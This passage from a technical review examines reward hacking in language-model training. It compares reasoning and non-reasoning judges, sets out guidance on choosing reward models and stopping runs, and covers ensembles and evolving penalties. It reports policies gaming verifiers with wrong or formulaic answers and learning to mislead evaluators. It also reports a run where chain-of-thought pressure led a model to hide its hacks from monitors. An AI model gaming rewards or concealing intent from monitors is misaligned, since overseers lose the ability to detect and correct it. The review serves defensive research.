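| Raychev and colleagues | Stories | Verdicts alone | A non-reasoning model | Non-reasoning judge, in seven of eight settings |
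| Liu and colleagues, main runs | Varied requests | The gold judge's reasoning and scores | A reasoning model | Reasoning judge |
| Liu and colleagues, without distillation | Varied requests | Scores alone | A reasoning model | Neither |

The type of task can't explain the disagreement, because Raychev and colleagues also studied an open-ended task and got better results without reasoning. Reasoning also has some support on tasks with checkable answers. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), another ByteDance report, argues that reasoning makes exploitation harder, and gives accuracies of 99.3% for a verifier that reasons and 82.7% for one that doesn't. These accuracies are weak evidence for that argument, since the verifier that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiment was more accurate than the model it came from.

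Huang and colleagues' verifiers had a reference answer, so they only had to decide whether two short answers matched. Without a reference, non-reasoning judges are easy to exploit even on school math. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against judges that read only the problem and the solution. The reward was the judge's preference for "Yes" over "No". Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

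When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with this reward.

Many of the answers the judges accepted from these policies were fluent solutions with a mistake, such as a wrong final sum, that comparing the answer with the reference would have exposed. Unlike xVerify, Wang's judges were not specially trained as verifiers, so the missing reference may not be the only reason they failed.

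The judge's starting model also made a large difference. With the smaller policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training. An OLMo judge of about the same size, with the same form and prompt, went from 27% to 89%.

A judge can partly replace a missing reference by solving the problem itself, if its solution doesn't depend on the response. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on school math using their own verdicts as the reward, while limiting the policies' reasoning to keep their accuracy low. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. When told to recompute the solution and compare, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% of them when it had to commit to its own answer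 before using the policy's.

Zhou's result helps explain why reasoning can make a judge either harder or easier to exploit. A judge that starts its reasoning from the policy's response can repeat the response's mistakes, as the gold judge did when it accepted the invented rule. On math problems that the judge can solve, it avoids this by working out its own solution independently of the response.

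Having a judge write its own answer first is unlikely to work as well on open-ended requests, because they have no single answer to match. GPT-4.1 is instructed to do this when judging responses to Arena-Hard's hard prompts, yet the policy trained against the pairwise reasoning judge still scored 86.2% on them.

Two comparisons show that a judge's training can change the result even when both judges reason. One is between Liu and colleagues' two 4-billion-parameter judges. In the other, Lyu and colleagues retested the verifier that had failed in Huang and colleagues' experiment and compared it with the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning had raised the verifier's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it had also raised the share of problems on which the verifier accepted a lone symbol from 13% to 63%.

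The same factor partly reconciles the two open-ended experiments. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned from verdicts alone, because their gold judge wrote no reasoning to copy. They therefore resemble Liu and colleagues' judges trained without distillation, which also failed to produce policies with high gold scores. Between their peak and the end of training, Raychev and colleagues' policies lost an average of 130 Elo points with reasoning judges and 60 with non-reasoning judges.

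In both open-ended experiments, the policies with the highest gold scores were usually trained with judges that worked like the gold judge, which used reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment but not in Raychev and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues suggest that preferences shared by the training and gold judges could explain part of their result, though they did not test this. Their non-reasoning judges were not clearly safe from exploitation either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

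Changing only the instructions to the gold judges can reverse which policy they prefer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three frontier models to evaluate a policy trained on medical questions. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy had learned to satisfy the rubric's criteria while neglecting qualities it left out, such as relevance and conciseness.

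Using a gold judge from another model family only partly solves the problem. After Zhou's policy had trained against a Qwen judge, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel that required all three judges to accept an answer let through 55% of the wrong ones.

The judges' training and the choice of gold standard therefore explain the conflicting results better than whether the judges reasoned. In math, researchers can check answers against known solutions, so there is little doubt that the policy exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier. On open-ended tasks, both the training reward and the gold score came from language models that may share weaknesses. Human ratings of Liu and colleagues' policies at several points before and after the rapid rise in gold score would show whether the reasoning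 judges had first produced any real improvement.

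## Choosing a reward model and monitoring the training run

No architecture has proved safe in every setting, so the choice should depend on whether a rule can check the answer, whether a reference answer exists, how close the policy's responses are in quality, and how long the run will be. The evidence is strongest for the first factor.

### Matching the reward model to the task

If a rule can check the answer, the rule should supply the reward, because rules almost never accepted a wrong math answer in Huang and colleagues' tests. A learned verifier is worth adding only if the rules reject many correct answers, which a developer can find out by reading a hundred or so rejections. The verifier should then check only the answers the rules reject. xVerify is the strongest candidate, and the evidence for it is fairly good, but that evidence doesn't extend to non-reasoning verifiers in general.

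Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that these models are often better at picking the best of several finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and policies can exploit them severely. A reward for the final answer is the safer default for training.

When no rule can check a response but a good reference answer exists, the reward model should be given that answer. The evidence for this is moderate, because Shen and colleagues' policy improved for longer when the judge had a correct answer, but on different tasks. The reward model should also process the response and the reference together, as PrefBERT does, instead of comparing separate embeddings of them, though PrefBERT's good results don't show how much this design helped.

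When there is no reference answer, a developer can next check how often the policy's responses are equally good by sampling pairs of responses to 100 prompts and asking people to compare them, with ties allowed. If most pairs tie, the reward should allow ties too, which favors a pointwise model with discretized scores. If people see consistent differences that a pointwise model misses, a pairwise model may be worth the extra compute. The evidence for this is weak, because the main comparisons of the two also changed how the model's output was converted into a reward. Computing win rates from a pointwise model's scores takes little extra compute, so a developer can try that first.

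For a short run, a pointwise model built from the policy's own model family is a reasonable default, and Malik and colleagues' 17 training runs support matching the family. The run may need to be very short, however. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy against one pointwise model for counseling and another for creative writing. In both cases the policy's performance peaked well before step 200.

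For longer runs, there is better evidence for using a larger reward model and more preference data than for changing the architecture. A reasoning judge may also help. The survey finds that generative reward models typically beat scalar ones built from the same model on some reasoning tasks, but mostly when choosing among finished answers. In training with reasoning judges, the best results came partly from a policy that had learned to mislead the evaluator.

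### What judging costs

Suppose each call to a reasoning judge produces about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The last column assumes a run of 500 steps with 64 prompts per step.

| Method | Calls for 8 responses | Tokens per prompt | Calls for 16 responses | Tokens for the run, 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 8 | 8,000 | 16 | 256 million |
| Compare each with two fixed anchors | 16 | 16,000 | 32 | 512 million |
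| Compare every pair once | 28 | 28,000 | 120 | 896 million |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 | 56,000 | 240 | 1.79 billion |

A pointwise model with a linear head also needs eight calls, but it writes no reasoning, so it uses far less compute than any option in the table. The fair baseline for a reasoning judge that makes 56 pairwise comparisons is a pointwise reasoning judge that scores each response seven times and averages the scores, since both use the same number of tokens. The published comparisons of pairwise and pointwise training did not match budgets this way.

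For high volumes, the survey suggests cascades, in which a model that uses little compute handles the easy cases. If a pointwise model settled 70% of the pairs by a wide score gap and a reasoning judge compared the rest in both orders, token use would fall from 56,000 to about 17,000. But a successful exploit of the pointwise model also produces a wide gap, so the judge would never check it. Sending the judge a random sample of the settled pairs would reveal the problem. Starting the cascade with rules is safer because rules rarely accept a wrong answer.

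### A pilot with two candidates

A pilot tests the final two candidates on the actual policy. All runs should use the same starting policy, prompts and optimizer settings. If the developer is training the reward models, both should use the same preference data. Three short runs per candidate give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. If one candidate is pairwise and the other pointwise, the pilot should also include runs that train on win rates computed from the pointwise scores. Otherwise, like most published comparisons, it can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of using win rates as the reward.

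A judge from a different model family than the policy and the reward models should score the saved checkpoints, as in the rescoring procedure described earlier. Using several judges makes the result less dependent on the biases of any one. Baldo and colleagues rescored their counseling runs with three judges, and quality scores from all three peaked and then fell when the pointwise model was the only reward.

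Judges can share a weakness, so people should also compare responses from the starting policy, the apparent best checkpoint and the last one, without knowing which is which. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. It also helps to have people rate some of the highest-reward responses, where exploits are most likely to appear, and to keep those ratings separate because the responses aren't a representative sample.

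The better candidate is the one with the higher outside score at the point where the developer would stop training. If the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, the cheaper one is preferable.

### Signs that training should stop

The clearest sign of exploitation is a training reward that keeps rising while the outside score falls. The problem isn't visible from the reward curve alone. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, the share of responses that the verifier accepted rose by 30 percentage points during training while correctness fell by 28 points, and the same thing happened in all five repeats. A single outside score can swing by chance, so it makes sense to wait for low scores at two checkpoints in a row before stopping the run.

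The team should pause training as soon as reward jumps suddenly, as it did in Huang and colleagues' collapsed run. The policy may have learned a real skill, so someone should spend a few minutes reading a few dozen of the responses whose reward rose most.

The third sign is that responses to different prompts begin to look alike. In Baldo and colleagues' counseling run, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story contained "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. A judge that reads responses one at a time can miss this pattern because a single such reply does no harm. A program can track the pattern by recording the most common opening, the most common words that don't appear in the prompt, and the average length.

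These counts are most useful when the outside judge has failed too. The Llama policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests kept scoring higher with its gold judge, but a count of refusals would have revealed the problem.

After stopping, the developer should return to the best earlier checkpoint. Saving checkpoints regularly therefore offers protection and takes little effort, so a more elaborate measure is worth using only if it works better.

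### Ensembles and cleaner preference data

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, in the hope that the others won't overrate a response that one overrates. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors.

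A short calculation shows why shared errors matter. If each of k models has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average has an error of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging four reward models halves the error if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the error by only 21%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 29%. The error that would still remain is common to all the models, and optimization can still exploit it.

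*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of four language models from different families, including the policy itself, on school math. The reward was the average log probability that the models gave to "Yes" when asked about a solution. This rule is fairly strict because one firm rejection lowers the average sharply. If three models give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.29. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising.

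Another approach is to remove misleading patterns from the preference data. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer one. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) added pairs that contained responses to other prompts. An on-topic response always beat an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tied, so length or formatting alone no longer predicted the winner. Its pairwise model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. For a policy trained with DPO on the model's preferences, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so this policy had less chance to find new exploits than one trained with GRPO.

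Baldo and colleagues tried retraining in a setting where the policy could search. They expanded their original set of about 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 more that penalized the exploits from their first counseling run, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The new policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

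### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, looks for exploits while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their rewards. It looks for bad habits among the responses that training is reinforcing, and it can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller judge checks every response against the whole list. The reward becomes

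r = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A response that scores 3.0 and triggers three penalties gets 1.5. The method drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it any longer.

The table compares this method with training on the reward model alone. The outside measures were MindEval, a test of simulated counseling conversations scored from 1 to 6, and a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

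| Task | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, steps 150–200 | With penalties, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Penalties improved the counseling score late in training by 0.45 points, but going back to the best checkpoint of the ordinary run would have gained 0.30 of those points without further training. In creative writing, it would have gained 2.9 of the penalties' 4.8 points. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of going back, because the best checkpoint scored highest partly by chance. The penalties still seem to provide a benefit beyond early stopping, though the counseling result rests on one run with each method.

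The method can't prevent an exploit from appearing, because it can only detect one that is already in the policy's responses. "Okay" spread just as quickly with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covered it. The policy also kept developing new habits, and the method was still adding penalties at step 187 of the counseling run. In creative writing, the method dropped a penalty for excessive length and had to add it back by step 45. Multi-turn conversations didn't prevent exploitation either, although they made the policy's repetition visible to the reward model.

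Both reward models in these experiments were pointwise. Dynalize could in principle work with any architecture, but its penalty would need rescaling. A half-point penalty would have little effect if scores within a group differ by ten points, and it would overwhelm a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

Two other general measures have less evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that GRPO's normalization amplifies unreliable scores, and reports less reward hacking when training accounts for the reward model's uncertainty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, and tests it with learned reward models, language-model judges and rules. When the learned reward model was most accurate, periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model worked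 slightly better than the gradient penalty.

### When a second reward takes over

Developers often add a second reward, for brevity or formatting, to correct a fault in the first. Li and colleagues show that this can fail badly. They trained Qwen3-4B on math problems with a rule-checked reward for correct answers and an equal reward for responses under 200 tokens. They measured success by pass@4, the share of problems the policy solves at least once in four attempts.

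| Reward | Wrong and short | Correct and long | Correct and short | pass@4 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.581 | 175 |

With the average, the policy learned to write a bare guess in nine tokens. A guess always earns the brevity reward, while an attempt to solve the problem earns the correctness reward only some of the time. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of GRPO, that when two rewards have equal weight, the policy comes to optimize the easier one, even if it initially favors the harder one. This can happen even if neither reward is faulty.

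Weighting brevity at 0.1 and correctness at 0.9 didn't help, with a pass@4 of 0.213. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity's weight is 0.5 or 0.1. But removing this division didn't prevent the collapse either. In a second setting, which rewarded negative answers, the same weights worked for Qwen3-4B but only delayed the collapse of a smaller model.

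The reward in the last row of the table worked because it gave wrong answers no credit for being short but still gave correct long answers some credit. When an answer had to be both correct and short to earn any reward, the policy lost its incentive to give correct long answers and went back to guessing.

To decide which reward comes first, Li and colleagues train the policy briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves it least, measured by KL divergence per token. This method selected the correctness reward every time. On math, the other rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. However, those other rewards were artificial, and a program checked correctness. On an open-ended task, the main reward would be a learned model, and making other rewards depend on it would do nothing to stop the policy from exploiting that model.

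### Keeping the written reasoning out of the reward

Many policies write out their reasoning before they respond, and that reasoning can reveal an exploit that isn't visible in the response. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its reasoning, and that this can work far better than looking at actions and outputs alone. Penalizing the policy whenever the monitor found something produced better agents under light optimization. But thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains that with enough optimization pressure, the models learned to hide their intent.

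A more recent example is a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run, which was not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

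Over the same run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the second figure is a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

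A judge or an evolving penalty should therefore receive only the final response. Developers can still read the reasoning to decide when to stop a run or which reward model to replace. However, the reasoning can change even when it isn't scored. In Baldo and colleagues' run, the creative writing reward model scored only finished stories, yet the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.
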